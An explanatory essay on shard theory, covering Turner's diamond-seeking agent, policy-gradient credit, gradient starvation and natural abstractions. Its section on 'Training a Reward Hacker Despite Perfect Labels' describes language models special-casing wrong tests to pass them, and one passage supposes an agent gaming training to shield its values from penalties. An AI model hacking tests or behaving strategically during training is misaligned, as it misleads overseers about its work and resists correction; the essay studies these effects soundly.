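# Shard theory and whether learned values survive further reinforcement learning

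## The diamond-seeking agent and how it is trained

Shard theory is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. It examines how the rewards an agent gets in training relate to the values it ends up with. Part of the debate about it concerns an imaginary agent that likes diamonds. The designers first reward this agent for walking up to diamonds, and it learns to seek them out. They then train it on mazes and chess, because an agent that can only walk up to diamonds has few uses. The question is what keeps it caring about diamonds through this later training.

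Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory as an account of human values in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (September 2022), which illustrates the idea with a friend's smile. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, and learning then strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. This gives the person an influence on later decisions that becomes active in the right circumstances. In *Shard Theory: An Overview*, David Udell (2022) extended the claim to reinforcement learners in general, including artificial networks, though he added that the attempt would probably not succeed. In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Leon Lang (2023) agreed with a fair amount of it but thought that, for artificial agents, it did not yet make enough concrete and formal predictions to count as a theory. The diamond agent is a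 reasonable case in which to look for such predictions.

### Three ways of training one network

The agent's behaviour comes from a policy network, a neural network that maps the agent's observations to probabilities over its actions. The last layer scores each available action, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities, with higher scores making actions more likely. The earlier layers learn to help produce good scores. Designers can train these layers in several ways, and the diamond agent goes through three of them.

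Self-supervised learning trains a network to predict parts of its data from other parts, with no reward. The designers might hide a patch of an image, or the next word of a caption, and adjust the weights until the network's predictions improve. A network that predicts the caption of a photograph of a ring does better if part of it represents whether the stone is a diamond. A circuit that represents whether a particular kind of thing is present is a recogniser, and predictive training can produce recognisers for many things without anyone listing them in advance.

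In imitation learning, the network is trained on recordings of someone else acting, usually a person. For each recorded situation, the designers adjust the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the action the person took. There is still no reward. If the people in the recordings tend to walk towards diamonds, the network will tend to as well, whether or not it has learned why they did so.

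The third method, policy gradient, is the one that uses reward. The agent acts, the designers score the result, and the training rule makes actions more likely when they did better than expected and less likely when they did worse. For one action *a*, taken on observation *o*, the change in the weights θ is

Δθ = α · A(o, a) · ∇θ log πθ(a | o)

Here πθ(a | o) is the probability the network gave to the action. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The advantage A is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. α is a small number that sets the step size.

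Suppose the agent stands in front of a diamond and can approach it or turn away. The network scores both actions equally, so each has a probability of one half. The designers give a reward of one for approaching and zero for turning away, so the policy's average reward is one half. If the agent approaches, its reward is a half above average, and the update raises the score for approaching and lowers the score for turning away. If it turns away, its reward is a half below average, and the update makes turning away less likely, which has the same effect because there are only two actions. If the update acts directly on the two scores with a step size of one, a single update raises the probability of approaching from 50 to about 62 per cent. Approaching produces smaller updates as it becomes more likely. Once the agent approaches 95 times in 100, the average reward is 0.95, so approaching beats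 it by only 0.05 and changes the scores very little.

In practice the designers do not know the average, so they often train a second function, called a critic, to estimate it. Lang points out that the critic can also generalise wrongly, in which case training strengthens actions that never led towards reward.

In a real network, a long computation produces the scores, and the update runs backwards through it. Each weight changes according to how much a small adjustment to it would have altered the log probability of the action. If the score for approaching depends on a diamond recogniser, the update changes the connection from the recogniser to the score and, in general, the weights inside the recogniser. A circuit that made no difference to the action does not change. In a policy-gradient agent, this calculation is credit assignment, the part of learning that determines which computations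 a reward strengthens or weakens.

### Shards, bids and drift

A shard is a learned circuit that pushes for certain actions when its context activates it. *Shard Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion takes place, gives nearly the same definition and adds that a shard that gains reinforcement becomes more likely to fire again on similar inputs. A shard can be simple. Udell describes a baby whose first shard does little more than reach for any bright red disk in view, because red disks have turned out to be lollipops. Anything that looks like planning appears only after many rewards and much chaining of such reflexes.

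Lang defines a shard roughly as a set of computations that helped the agent get reward in the past, whether or not they still do. He imagines replacing the reward function with one that never gives any reward. With some algorithms, the updates would then stop and the agent would go on behaving exactly as before. So a learned behaviour can persist after the reward that produced it is gone, at least when no other training acts on the same weights. The diamond agent does not have that protection, because its training continues.

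"Shard" is broader than "value" in ordinary speech. Pope and Turner were willing to say that a person has a donut shard but reluctant to say that the person values donuts. For the diamond agent, a mechanical sense of "value" is more useful. In this sense, a value is a recogniser together with the connections through which it steers action, so the agent values diamonds if something in its network registers a diamond and this changes what the agent does.

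Several shards can be active at once, and they may favor different actions. A shard's bid is the set of scores it gives to the available actions, and its activation strength is how heavily that bid counts in a given context. Suppose the agent is at a chessboard and there is a diamond on the far side of the room. The diamond shard bids for crossing the room, and a chess shard bids for moving the bishop. If the chess shard is much more active, the agent will probably move the bishop. (Lang's equation for this multiplies each bid by its shard's activation strength and adds the results.) This account doesn't require shards to be cleanly separate objects in the weights, and in real networks they may well not be.

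Value drift is a substantial change in the balance of influence among an agent's shards. Turner restricts the term to changes caused by reinforcement and to shards active in everyday situations. He does not say how large a change must be to count as substantial, so the definition does not settle borderline cases. An agent that also learns to play chess has not drifted if it still seeks diamonds about as often as before, but it has if it now chooses chess wherever it used to seek diamonds.

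### Keeping the concept and keeping the motive

"Does the agent still care about diamonds?" combines two questions, and the dispute between Turner and Lang is hard to follow without separating them. The first is whether a recogniser is still in the weights, even if it doesn't affect the agent's actions (retention). The second is how much a shard changes what the agent does (influence).

An agent could still recognise diamonds after it stops seeking them, just as someone who gave up collecting stamps twenty years ago still recognises a stamp but throws it away. The network's diamond recogniser might fire as reliably as before while the connections from it to the action scores have shrunk to zero, so the agent would identify a diamond and walk past it. In a milder case, the connections survive but the activation strength drops in some contexts, so the agent ignores diamonds inside mazes but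 seeks them everywhere else.

If the agent loses its diamond recogniser, the diamond shard loses its influence too, because it has nothing to respond to. But the shard could also lose its influence while the recogniser stays intact. An argument that shows only that the recogniser persists therefore doesn't show that the agent would keep seeking diamonds.

Whether the diamond recogniser outlasts the diamond shard also depends on how the network is wired. Udell notes that shards are subcircuits of one large network and may or may not share feature detectors. If the agent's predictions and several of its shards all use the diamond recogniser, it is likely to survive the decline of any one shard. If only the diamond shard uses it, nothing will use it once that shard stops activating, and any training term that shrinks unused weights could remove it.

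To check whether the network has retained its diamond recogniser, a researcher can train a simple classifier on the network's internal activations and see whether it can tell scenes with a diamond from scenes without one. To check whether the recogniser influences the agent's choices, the researcher has to strengthen or weaken it directly and see whether those choices change. Watching the agent's behaviour is a poor substitute for either test, because an agent that walks up to every diamond might be responding to shininess.

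### Turner's training story

The diamond-seeking agent comes from *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022), a thought experiment published on 6 October 2022. Turner picked diamonds because they are a simple target. Nobody has to specify what humans value, or what future they want, and the exercise still tests whether designers can aim an AI at something they chose. He says that he made up the details and that many of them will turn out to be wrong, and he thought language modelling a likelier route to general AI than this sort of reinforcement learning. He wants an agent with a strong diamond shard, probably among others, that ends up making a great many diamonds. He is not aiming for a pure diamond maximiser, which would judge every option by the number of diamonds it yields. In a note dated 16 December 2022, he called that aim "extremely hard and anti-natural".

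The designers first use self-supervised learning to train a very large network to predict several kinds of data at once, with more examples of diamonds than usual. Turner expects the network to form a diamond recogniser at this stage, before it receives any reward. This expectation depends on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that quite different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts for describing the world. If that is false, the network may have no humanlike diamond concept for the later stages to build on.

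Next the designers add an output for actions and an internal memory, and train the network to imitate people, first in simulation and then in a physical robot. Some of the recordings show people walking to diamonds because they want them. When reward training starts, the agent already moves competently and sometimes approaches diamonds, so the policy gradient can reinforce that behavior.

The agent then receives reward when it gets near a diamond. Each update favours the stretches of behaviour in a batch of experience that led to the diamond over those that did not. But a diamond is also a gem, a shiny thing and an object, and reward alone does not determine which of these the agent learns to respond to. Turner expects it to respond to diamonds mainly because the network already contains a diamond recogniser, so a small change to the weights would produce a rule like "if diamond seen, then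 move towards it". He presents this as a guess about what gradient descent can easily learn.

Turner also has the designers stage contrast cases, in which they replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs, or something white and shiny that is not a diamond, and penalise the agent for approaching. In principle they could inspect the network and keep altering the scene until the diamond recogniser is the only internal feature that distinguishes rewarded approaches from penalised ones. Turner wants this done early, before the agent realises it is in training, because an agent that knew might avoid the sapphires only to stop the penalties from changing its fondness for shiny things. He is not worried about a few mistakes, since an accidental reward near a wall might leave a weak habit of turning round at walls, which can coexist with a strong diamond shard without doing harm.

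The curriculum then adds simulated chess and increasingly difficult mazes. Every task ends with the agent near a diamond and receiving a reward. The designers never reset the agent between tasks, so its memory carries over, and predictive training continues throughout.

Suppose the agent explores a maze, finds the way out, sees a diamond and gets its reward. Turner expects the update to extend the diamond shard and perhaps to create a new shard for solving mazes. Over many different tasks, he expects the diamond shard to gain the most, because a diamond is present at every reward, and he concludes that its recogniser has a kind of "job security". Much of this argument depends on whether the diamond shard was active early in the maze. The update credits only computations that made a difference to the agent's choices, and the diamond is out of sight at the first fork. Turner answers that the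 agent "probably realized" at the start that a diamond lay at the end, so the shard was already active. If it was not, and the early turns came from a general habit of exploring, those turns give the diamond shard no credit.

### The exchange between Lang and Turner

Lang was a scholar in the winter 2022 cohort of SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and Turner had commented on an early version of his post on shard theory. On 19 January 2023, six days after publishing that post, Lang put some rough notes about the diamond story on his LessWrong shortform page. He wanted to know how the agent stays motivated by diamonds while it does things as remote from them as solving mazes. He also did not understand Turner's statement that reward events keep "pinging" (since changed to "crediting") the diamond abstraction as responsible for reward. Lang could see how reward might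 strengthen or reshape a circuit, but not what pinging was.

Turner replied that credit assignment, by which he meant the policy gradient, credits the diamond-recognising circuit with producing reward and so keeps it in the network's weights. Lang answered that he had imagined the circuit existing independently of reinforcement learning and staying simply because it is a good abstraction for predicting the world.

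Both of these are claims about retention. Lang had originally asked about motivation, which is a matter of influence, and he told Turner in the same reply that this concern was still unanswered. The diamond story can't show which account of retention is right, because the designers in it reward the agent beside a diamond at the end of every task and never stop the predictive training. If the recogniser survived, that would fit both accounts. Telling them apart would require a network that lacks either the reward or the continued predictive training.

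## The view that reward credit keeps the value in the network

Turner's account of retention follows from how the policy gradient assigns credit. When the diamond shard guides the agent to a diamond and the reward is above average, the update strengthens the diamond recogniser and its connections to the action scores. Turner expects this to keep happening as long as the diamond shard guides the agent's decisions. This is all he meant by "crediting" the diamond concept, or "pinging" it in the wording that confused Lang. The update changes the recogniser because the decision depended on the recogniser, without a separate step that looks for the concept.

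The amount of credit the recogniser gets depends on how strongly it is connected to the action scores. If it has no connection, it gets no credit, however reliably it fires. On Turner's account, then, the network retains a value because that value influences actions. This account predicts that if the diamond shard lost all its influence, reward would no longer maintain its recogniser, which would then last only if something else used it or nothing degraded it.

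A weight that no update changes stays as it is, so the recogniser can persist without reward. Reward credit matters when something weakens the recogniser, such as weight decay (a training term that steadily shrinks weights) or updates from chess games that repurpose the same weights. If the recogniser weakens slightly, the agent walks past a few diamonds and its average reward falls. Approaching a diamond then earns more than the average again, so the next updates push the weights back. Reward credit can repair damage in this way, provided the damage lowers the agent's reward.

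### Starving rival concepts

Besides being damaged, the diamond concept could be displaced by a new one, because the agent's predictive training keeps producing concepts. Some may be what Turner calls "alien" concepts, which have no human equivalent. If one of them picked out the rewarded objects as well as the diamond concept does, the agent could start acting on it instead. Turner answers that gradient starvation would limit this. The diamond shard already gets the agent its reward, so the updates have little left to correct, and the connections from a new concept to the action scores barely grow. This is part of what he means by the diamond concept's "job security". He separately argues that a clever enough agent would protect the concept on purpose. He claims that gradient starvation keeps the agent from acting exclusively on alien concepts, which leaves room for them to have some influence.

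The term "gradient starvation" comes from supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it for a case in which the most frequent features of a class slow down the learning of rarer ones. That would favour diamonds, since one is present at every reward. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a fuller theory for networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With two classes, the size of the update from one example is proportional to the probability the network assigns to the wrong label. Once a single feature has brought the network to 99 per cent confidence in the right label, the update is a fiftieth of what it was at 50 per cent. Only that smaller update is left for learning any other feature that could have helped with the example.

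They first showed this with a small network that separated two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line was enough, the network relied on the horizontal axis and ignored the vertical one. The curve did not return with longer training, weight decay or a different optimiser.

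In a larger test, a network had to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers tinted the images so that colour agreed with the label 80 or 90 per cent of the time in training and 10 per cent of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave 23.7 per cent accuracy on the test images, against 73 per cent for a network trained on grey ones. The researchers then replaced weight decay with a penalty on large output scores, which stops the network from becoming so confident that other features get no gradient. Test accuracy rose to 68.4 per cent. The network still used colour, but it had learned the shapes as well. (They chose the strength of the penalty with access to the test images, so 68.4 per cent is probably flattering.)

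The formal result concerns two features. Let z₂* be the trained network's response to feature 2, and s₁ the strength of feature 1 in the training data as the network represents it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the final response to feature 2:

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this holds when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and some examples involve both. The proof covers two-class classification by a very wide network, whose output is close to a linear function of its weights and whose features hardly change during training.

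Part of this carries over to policy gradients. In the earlier choice between approaching a diamond and turning away, let p be the probability of approaching. With a step size of one, the average update to the score for approaching is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A rival concept that fires in the same scenes is trained by the same small update. Unlike a classifier, the agent learns only from the actions it takes. If the rival concept favours an action that the agent has almost stopped trying, the agent will rarely find out whether that action was better.

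However, starvation works only where the agent has little left to learn. Turner's curriculum gives it harder and harder mazes, so it keeps failing, its successes keep scoring well above the average, and any concept that helps with a maze can get plenty of gradient. This is in some tension with the other half of "job security", the steady credit from reward, because the diamond concept and its rivals both get credit while the agent is struggling and almost none once it has mastered its tasks. Designers also often penalise an agent for becoming too certain of its actions, so that it keeps exploring. If that penalty has the same effect as the one in the digit experiment, it would let rival concepts gain influence.

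The theorem also has little to do with retention. It takes the features as given and concerns which of them the network comes to use. The diamond agent's predictive training, however, creates new features, and reward does not starve the gradients that create them. At best, starvation protects the diamond concept's place in the agent's decisions, and it would do the same for any other concept that became strong early on. Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a network that studies a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once the network learns to follow the arrows, training no longer pushes it to learn chess. If the diamond agent first learned to approach shiny things, starvation would favour shininess, so Turner relies on his early contrast cases to prevent that. All the experiments in *Gradient Starvation* used classifiers, so extending the result to reinforcement learning is a plausible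 guess.

### What a reward strengthens

Turner's account rests on a more general claim he made in 2022, that reward is not the optimisation target. In his view a reward is an event that changes the agent's circuits, and the agent need not want it or even represent it. He imagines a trainer who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens circuits that recognise and pick up rubbish. Later the robot learns that the button causes the reward, but Turner doesn't expect it to seize the button, because its training never strengthened any thoughts about reward. The usual counterargument is that training selects agents for getting high reward. He replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a training environment is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

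Turner allows that capable agents will probably care about reward to some extent. In 2025 he added that he had overlooked language models, whose pretraining could let them think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, so rewards might strengthen those thoughts too. Lang endorses the general point in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*.

The retention argument needs something like the claim that the agent does not want reward itself, because an agent that did would treat diamonds as a means to reward and drop them once it found a better one. Even if that is true, the policy gradient favours whatever earns more reward, regardless of what the agent pursues. If a circuit that made no use of diamonds solved mazes faster, the updates would favour it. In November 2022, Turner changed his wording from saying that reward reinforces the computations that came before it to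 saying that it "chisels" circuits into the agent, because reward can also create new circuits.

Turner also holds that credit depends on the agent's internal state rather than its external situation. In a comment on the LessWrong post *An ML Interpretation of Shard Theory*, he gives the example of someone who touches a hot stove while convinced that they are riding a bike. He expects the pain to put them off cycling and leave their attitude to stoves unchanged. Policy gradients work in much the same way, because the update depends on what the network computed at the time. This is why reaching a diamond at the end of a maze gives the diamond shard no credit for the early turns unless the shard was active when the agent made them.

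The post itself includes doubts about whether networks divide into shards at all. It describes a "one-big-circuit" alternative, in which every reward slightly adjusts every part of the network. In the image classifier Inception V1, for example, curve detectors feed fur detectors, which feed dog detectors, and most features depend on many others. Researchers had found more separable circuits in language models, but had hardly studied the insides of large policy-gradient networks. If the diamond agent is one big circuit, its recogniser still gets credit for its effect on the action, but so does everything entangled with it, and a later update for chess could disturb all of these parts at once.

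In a footnote, Turner uses the neural tangent kernel to explain why he expects updates to extend the diamond circuit instead of building something new. For each pair of inputs, this kernel measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Analysing it shows which behaviours the network will learn quickly. Turner says the kernel seems to adapt during training, so that a network learns fastest the behaviours similar to those it already has. He gives the example of a person who already runs away from wolves. If a bear frightens them, a small change is enough to make them run from large furry animals in general.

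This is a reasonable argument for an early advantage. But once the agent has played a lot of chess, its chess circuits are existing features too, and by the same argument, later updates should build on them. The proof of the starvation theorem also assumes that the kernel stays nearly fixed, while the argument in Turner's footnote depends on the kernel changing, so the proof does not strictly apply to the network he describes.

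### Rewarding honest answers with bad reasoning

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested a consequence of this view in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. If training strengthens the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer itself, a model trained only on good answers could still pick up a bad habit that helped produce them.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so to pass it the model had to "hack" by writing the wrong answer into the program as a special case. When a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, it hacked 28 per cent of the time. The researchers then drew ten responses to each problem, selected ones without hacks, and used another model as a judge and a check by hand to remove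 any hacks that remained. This left 146 examples of honest code. They deleted the system prompt from these examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, although its training data contained only honest programs. A second copy, trained on the same kind of data with the system prompt left in, hacked less than before. The increase in the first model probably came from the reasoning it wrote before each program. The model mentioned the test cases in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20 per cent. In one passage, it considered a workaround for the wrong tests but then wrote the correct function.

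The effect also depended on how much a model hacked to begin with. The same examples made GPT-4o hack more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates, hacked less after training. In all of them, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it. A language model can pass a trait to a copy of itself through seemingly unrelated text, which is called subliminal learning. This seems to work mainly between models with the same origin, so Azarbal and colleagues concluded from the results in other models that it could not be the whole explanation.

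Turner called the result a win for the view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. The result is evidence that checking final answers is not enough, but the written reasoning was part of the text that the model learned to reproduce, so the training rewarded it directly. A commenter on the post distinguished the claim that training makes a visible line of reasoning more common, which the experiment supports, from the claim that training strengthens the internal computation that produced the output. The commenter was less sure of the second claim, because gradient updates make whatever change most easily raises the probability of the same words, and this could strengthen a different computation from the original one. Turner's diamond argument depends on the second claim, because the agent's recogniser is not something it writes down.

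Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would help separate the two. Several commenters suggested this, one guessing that most of the extra hacking would vanish, and Azarbal agreed that it would be valuable. Another commenter asked whether the hacking would persist through ordinary reinforcement learning that always filtered out hacks. That is close to the question about the diamond agent, but the original experiment did not test it. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on selected examples, which resembles a policy gradient that strengthens good responses but never weakens bad ones.

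The nearest thing to a replication is a similar experiment by other researchers. In a comment on it, Azarbal said stricter filtering of the reasoning had reduced the misbehaviour but not eliminated it. She thought both experiments probably combined the effects of suspicious reasoning and subliminal learning, and that these two effects would be tricky to separate.

Another possible explanation is that the filter may have missed a few hacks. *Countdown-Code*, a study of models that can tamper with their own tests, found that hacks making up 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data were enough to teach hacking. One per cent of 146 examples is one or two, and the judge had missed two or three, which Azarbal found and removed. But the researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and nobody needed a judge to spot the hacks. Missed hacks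 therefore seem unlikely to explain all of the effect.

It is harder to rule out that reading about hacking is enough to cause it. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it, which could raise or lower the rate of hacking (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). The reasoning about test cases may have had a similar effect, in which case we would learn little from the result about how credit reaches the computation behind a decision.

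### When another shard is better at mazes

Lang raised a more direct objection in his notes on the diamond story. The diamond shard may not be the best part of the network for solving mazes. A specialised maze shard could plan better, and each update might then make the diamond shard a little less active in mazes, until it no longer activates at the start of one. He repeated the point after Turner's first reply, arguing that when a new task comes up, either the diamond shard learns to handle it or its activation weakens in that context and another shard takes over. The second outcome might be simpler if the diamond shard has become so complicated that attaching more behaviour to it is hard. If this happened with enough tasks, the diamond shard could lose all its influence.

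Turner replied that Lang had attributed too strong a claim to him. He said the diamond shard does not have to be active in every context, and it is fine for the agent to have maze and game shards that activate without it. He called this a quantitative question, and thought an agent that cared about games and diamonds would still make diamonds. He agreed that the shard could lose influence in some ways, but did not find Lang's mechanism plausible.

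Turner is right that the diamond shard doesn't need to control behavior in every task, but the concession weakens his retention argument. The diamond concept was supposed to be secure because it gets credit at every reward. If the diamond shard is inactive in mazes, it gets no credit there, and only the remaining tasks can reinforce it. The shard would probably survive if mazes made up a tenth of training, but it might not if they made up nearly all of it, and the outcome would depend on how much the maze updates disturb the weights that the shard uses. Turner doesn't estimate either quantity. Working out when credit raises or lowers a shard's influence requires a more explicit model than either of them used in the exchange.

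### The comparison with people

Turner appeals to experience with people instead of giving an estimate. People don't usually lose their important values when they try a fun new activity. Parents who want a child to care about the community don't need a plan to stop school from giving the child other interests. The child will develop some and can still care about the community.

The comparison has some support. *Shard Theory* treats the neocortex roughly as a reinforcement learner that receives its rewards from older parts of the brain. On AXRP, an interview podcast about AI risk, Pope argued that the brain and modern AI systems learn in strikingly similar ways. He said both gain most of their abilities by predicting incoming data, and a smaller amount of reinforcement learning directs those abilities. The brain's reward circuitry also keeps operating throughout life, much as the diamond agent's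 rewards and predictive training continue.

But people have sources of stability that the diamond agent lacks. In the same interview, Pope said the genome builds in some behaviour directly, including reflexes and a tendency for the eyes to follow faces. It can also change what an animal wants without any new reward. In one experiment, researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected a compound that made the rats' bodies react as if they were starved of salt, and the rats went straight to the sprayer, even though every reward they had received from it was negative. Pope's explanation is that the genome had equipped them to learn where salt was and to seek it when they needed it. Some lasting human values may depend on similar circuitry, in which case their survival is weak evidence that values would last in a network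 shaped only by the policy gradient.

People also learn to find new things rewarding. A dog that always hears a certain sound before a treat comes to find the sound itself rewarding, and Pope thinks humans acquire reinforcers in the same way. Such a reinforcer could maintain a value for some time after the original reward stops. The diamond agent's critic might do something similar if it learned to expect reward whenever a diamond came into view, but the simplest version of the agent has no critic. Pope warned in the interview that deep learning is very hard to reason about by analogy.

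Turner's examples are also fairly mild cases. Someone who takes up chess still eats dinner with their friends, so they keep acting on their other values. A closer analogy to a long run of mazes would be someone who moved abroad for ten years and did nothing but work. People do sometimes come back from that with different priorities.

Even when human values last, their persistence doesn't favour reward credit over Lang's explanation. Someone who takes up chess still enjoys seeing their friends and still has to predict what they will do. Either the enjoyment or the need to predict could keep the concept of a friend in place.

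## The view that usefulness for prediction keeps the concept

Lang proposed that the diamond recogniser stays because it helps the network predict the world, rather than because it gets credit for reward. He wrote only a couple of sentences about this, but the rest of the argument is easy to fill in.

The designers of the diamond agent never stop training it to predict its data. Suppose that data includes captioned photographs of rings, half with diamonds and half with glass stones. A network with a working diamond recogniser gives the right word a probability of 98 per cent. Without the recogniser it can only guess, so the right word gets 50 per cent. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right word, which is about 0.02 with the recogniser and 0.69 without it. Gradient descent lowers the average penalty, so if something damages the recogniser,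 the next few captions about rings produce updates that repair it.

This repair happens whether the agent approaches the diamond or ignores it, and whether or not diamonds earn a reward. Predictive training also gives far more feedback, because it produces an error for every hidden word or image patch, whereas finishing a maze produces only one reward. Recognising a diamond also helps to predict much more than the word "diamond". Diamonds scratch glass, people lock them in safes, and a customer who drops one will probably kneel to look for it. If many such predictions rely on the same recogniser, losing it would greatly increase prediction error.

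The argument depends on the data and is weaker for a concept that rarely matters to any prediction. If one example in a thousand shows a ring, losing the ring recogniser raises the average penalty by less than 0.001, and weight decay or the updates from more common examples might outweigh that. Turner's designers use more diamond examples than usual, which helps preserve the diamond concept.

### Why a network would form the concept at all

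Lang's argument starts from a network that already has a diamond recogniser. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Turner's story also relies on, is a reason to expect a network to form one, and to form it again if it is lost. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, describes natural abstractions as fairly low-dimensional summaries that capture information relevant for prediction.

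John Wentworth, the independent alignment researcher who proposed the hypothesis, explained it in episode 15 of AXRP. He thinks different learners share concepts, mostly the ones humans use, because very little information about any small part of the world travels far. Someone standing near a turning gear can't find out how one of its atoms is moving, because noise wipes out that information almost at once, but they could work out the speed of rotation from any patch of the gear. So anyone predicting the machine's behavior from outside will track the speed and ignore the atoms.

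Wentworth's telephone theorem makes part of this precise. Let X₀ be a small part of the world, and let X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on be layers around it, arranged so that anything X₀ does to a distant layer has to pass through all the layers in between. Write I(X₀; Xₙ) for the mutual information between X₀ and layer n, which measures how much the layer reveals about X₀. Then

I(X₀; X₁) ≥ I(X₀; X₂) ≥ I(X₀; X₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

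A quantity that never rises and can't go below zero has to level off. The theorem concerns what remains then, and Wentworth concludes that only information passed almost perfectly from layer to layer survives over long distances.

He also argues from how children learn words. By his rough count, a learner with no prior idea of which categories are worth naming would need about two to the power of a million labelled pictures to learn "apple" by brute force. Babies need one or two, so they must already have some sense of which things go together. If networks resemble babies, a network trained on enough pictures of jewellery would group diamonds together before anyone rewarded it for approaching them.

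Lang himself helped to write the main criticism, *Natural Abstractions* (2023). In it, Chan, Lang and Jenner split the hypothesis into separate claims and pointed out that no theorem yet supported the central one, that most learners converge on similar abstractions. They also objected that Wentworth's definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. For example, two particles might always be on the same side of some point. If we describe them by their two positions, each position gives information about the other, and an abstraction can summarise what they share. If we describe them instead by their centre of mass and the distance between them, as physicists also do, the shared information disappears.

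Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, and he expected this to be plenty for abstractions to converge. One of the critics doubted it, because the centre of mass of a large number of particles is a reasonable variable and isn't local. Wentworth accepted several of their other points, including that his theorems concern infinite distances while people use concepts at finite ones, and he later said that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. (The theory has moved on since then, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists later work by Wentworth and David Lorell.)

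The experimental evidence was also mixed. Chan and colleagues noted that different image networks often develop similar circuits. But in one set of experiments on a small algebra task, networks learned different representations, and in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

Lang's retention argument holds up against most of this criticism because it concerns a single network that already has the concept. It doesn't depend on whether another network would have learned the same concepts. The criticism is a stronger objection to the idea that a lost recogniser would come back in the same form, and to Turner's expectation that a humanlike one forms in the first place.

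### With and without continued prediction

The argument needs a prediction error that the recogniser reduces, and not every kind of training supplies one. If L is the average prediction penalty, each update to the weights that the diamond agent's predictive and reward training share is roughly

Δθ = −β ∇θ L + α · A(o, a) · ∇θ log πθ(a | o) − λθ

The first term comes from prediction, with strength β, the second is the policy gradient, and the third is weight decay, with strength λ. As long as β is large enough and the data contains diamonds, the first term can maintain the recogniser without the second. But if the agent had to predict only what it saw while walking through mazes, diamonds would appear in the data only during the last few seconds of each maze.

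Many language models, by contrast, are trained to predict text and then switched to other training, including reinforcement learning, often without any further predictive training. When predictive training stops, β is zero, and it no longer repairs a recogniser that was useful for prediction. The recogniser might still last because no update happens to disturb it. It might also last because the rewarded tasks use it, but that is Turner's explanation.

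Developers often add a penalty on the KL divergence between the retrained policy and the original, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. This protects the diamond recogniser indirectly, because if the original model used it to produce some answer, a retrained copy that lost it would answer differently and be penalised. However, the penalty usually applies only in situations that arise in the new training, so a model retrained only on mazes could lose the recogniser without being penalised.

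An agent may also have had no predictive training, as in Lang's own formal model. When he restated his worry about maze shards, he assumed for simplicity a policy network with no memory and no world model, which turns each observation directly into action probabilities. That model has no prediction loss, so his explanation of retention doesn't apply to it, and only reward credit could repair a damaged recogniser. He didn't contradict himself, because he built the model to study influence, but nothing derived from it can support his claim about why the circuit stays.

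Adding a critic to such an agent would bring back some prediction. If the critic shares layers with the policy and diamonds help it to estimate future reward, training to reduce its errors will maintain the recogniser, but only while diamonds still predict reward. Designers can also add predictive losses directly, which Chan and colleagues describe as a standard trick in reinforcement learning.

Lang would expect the recogniser to survive if a researcher stopped rewarding the agent near diamonds but left weight decay on and continued the predictive training. Continuing the rewards without the predictive training would test Turner's explanation.

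### Recognising diamonds without pursuing them

The prediction argument applies equally to an agent that seeks diamonds, one that avoids them and one that doesn't care. Let w be the strength of the connection from the recogniser to the score for approaching. The agent's captions don't pass through this connection, so changing it leaves the prediction penalty as it was:

∂L / ∂w = 0

Only reward and weight decay change w. Suppose the agent spends a long time on tasks that give the connection no credit, and weight decay removes one ten-thousandth of w at every update. After 10,000 updates, w has fallen to 37 per cent of its original strength, and after 50,000, to below 1 per cent. The recogniser still works as well as before, because the captions depend on it. Lang could therefore be right about why the concept stays and still have reason to worry about the agent's motivation.

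An exception is a network that predicts and acts through the same output. A language model predicting the next word of a story about a diamond collector uses much of the same machinery it would use to talk like a collector. In such a network, ∂L / ∂w can be nonzero, and training on more stories about collectors could maintain the pursuit of diamonds as well as the ability to recognise them.

### When a better concept comes along

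Usefulness for prediction protects a concept only until the network learns a more useful one. Early on, the agent might confuse diamonds with good glass imitations, and later it might learn to tell them apart by the way they bend light. If the updates improve the existing recogniser, the diamond shard becomes more accurate without any change to its own connections, and the agent stops approaching glass, as its designers would want.

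But the network could also build a new circuit that classifies the same objects differently, perhaps by some property of crystals that people have never named. Once all the agent's predictions use the new circuit, the old recogniser no longer reduces any error, and weight decay gradually shrinks its weights. The diamond shard still gets its input from the old recogniser, which fires less and less. The network then contains more information about diamonds than before, but its diamond shard has stopped responding to them.

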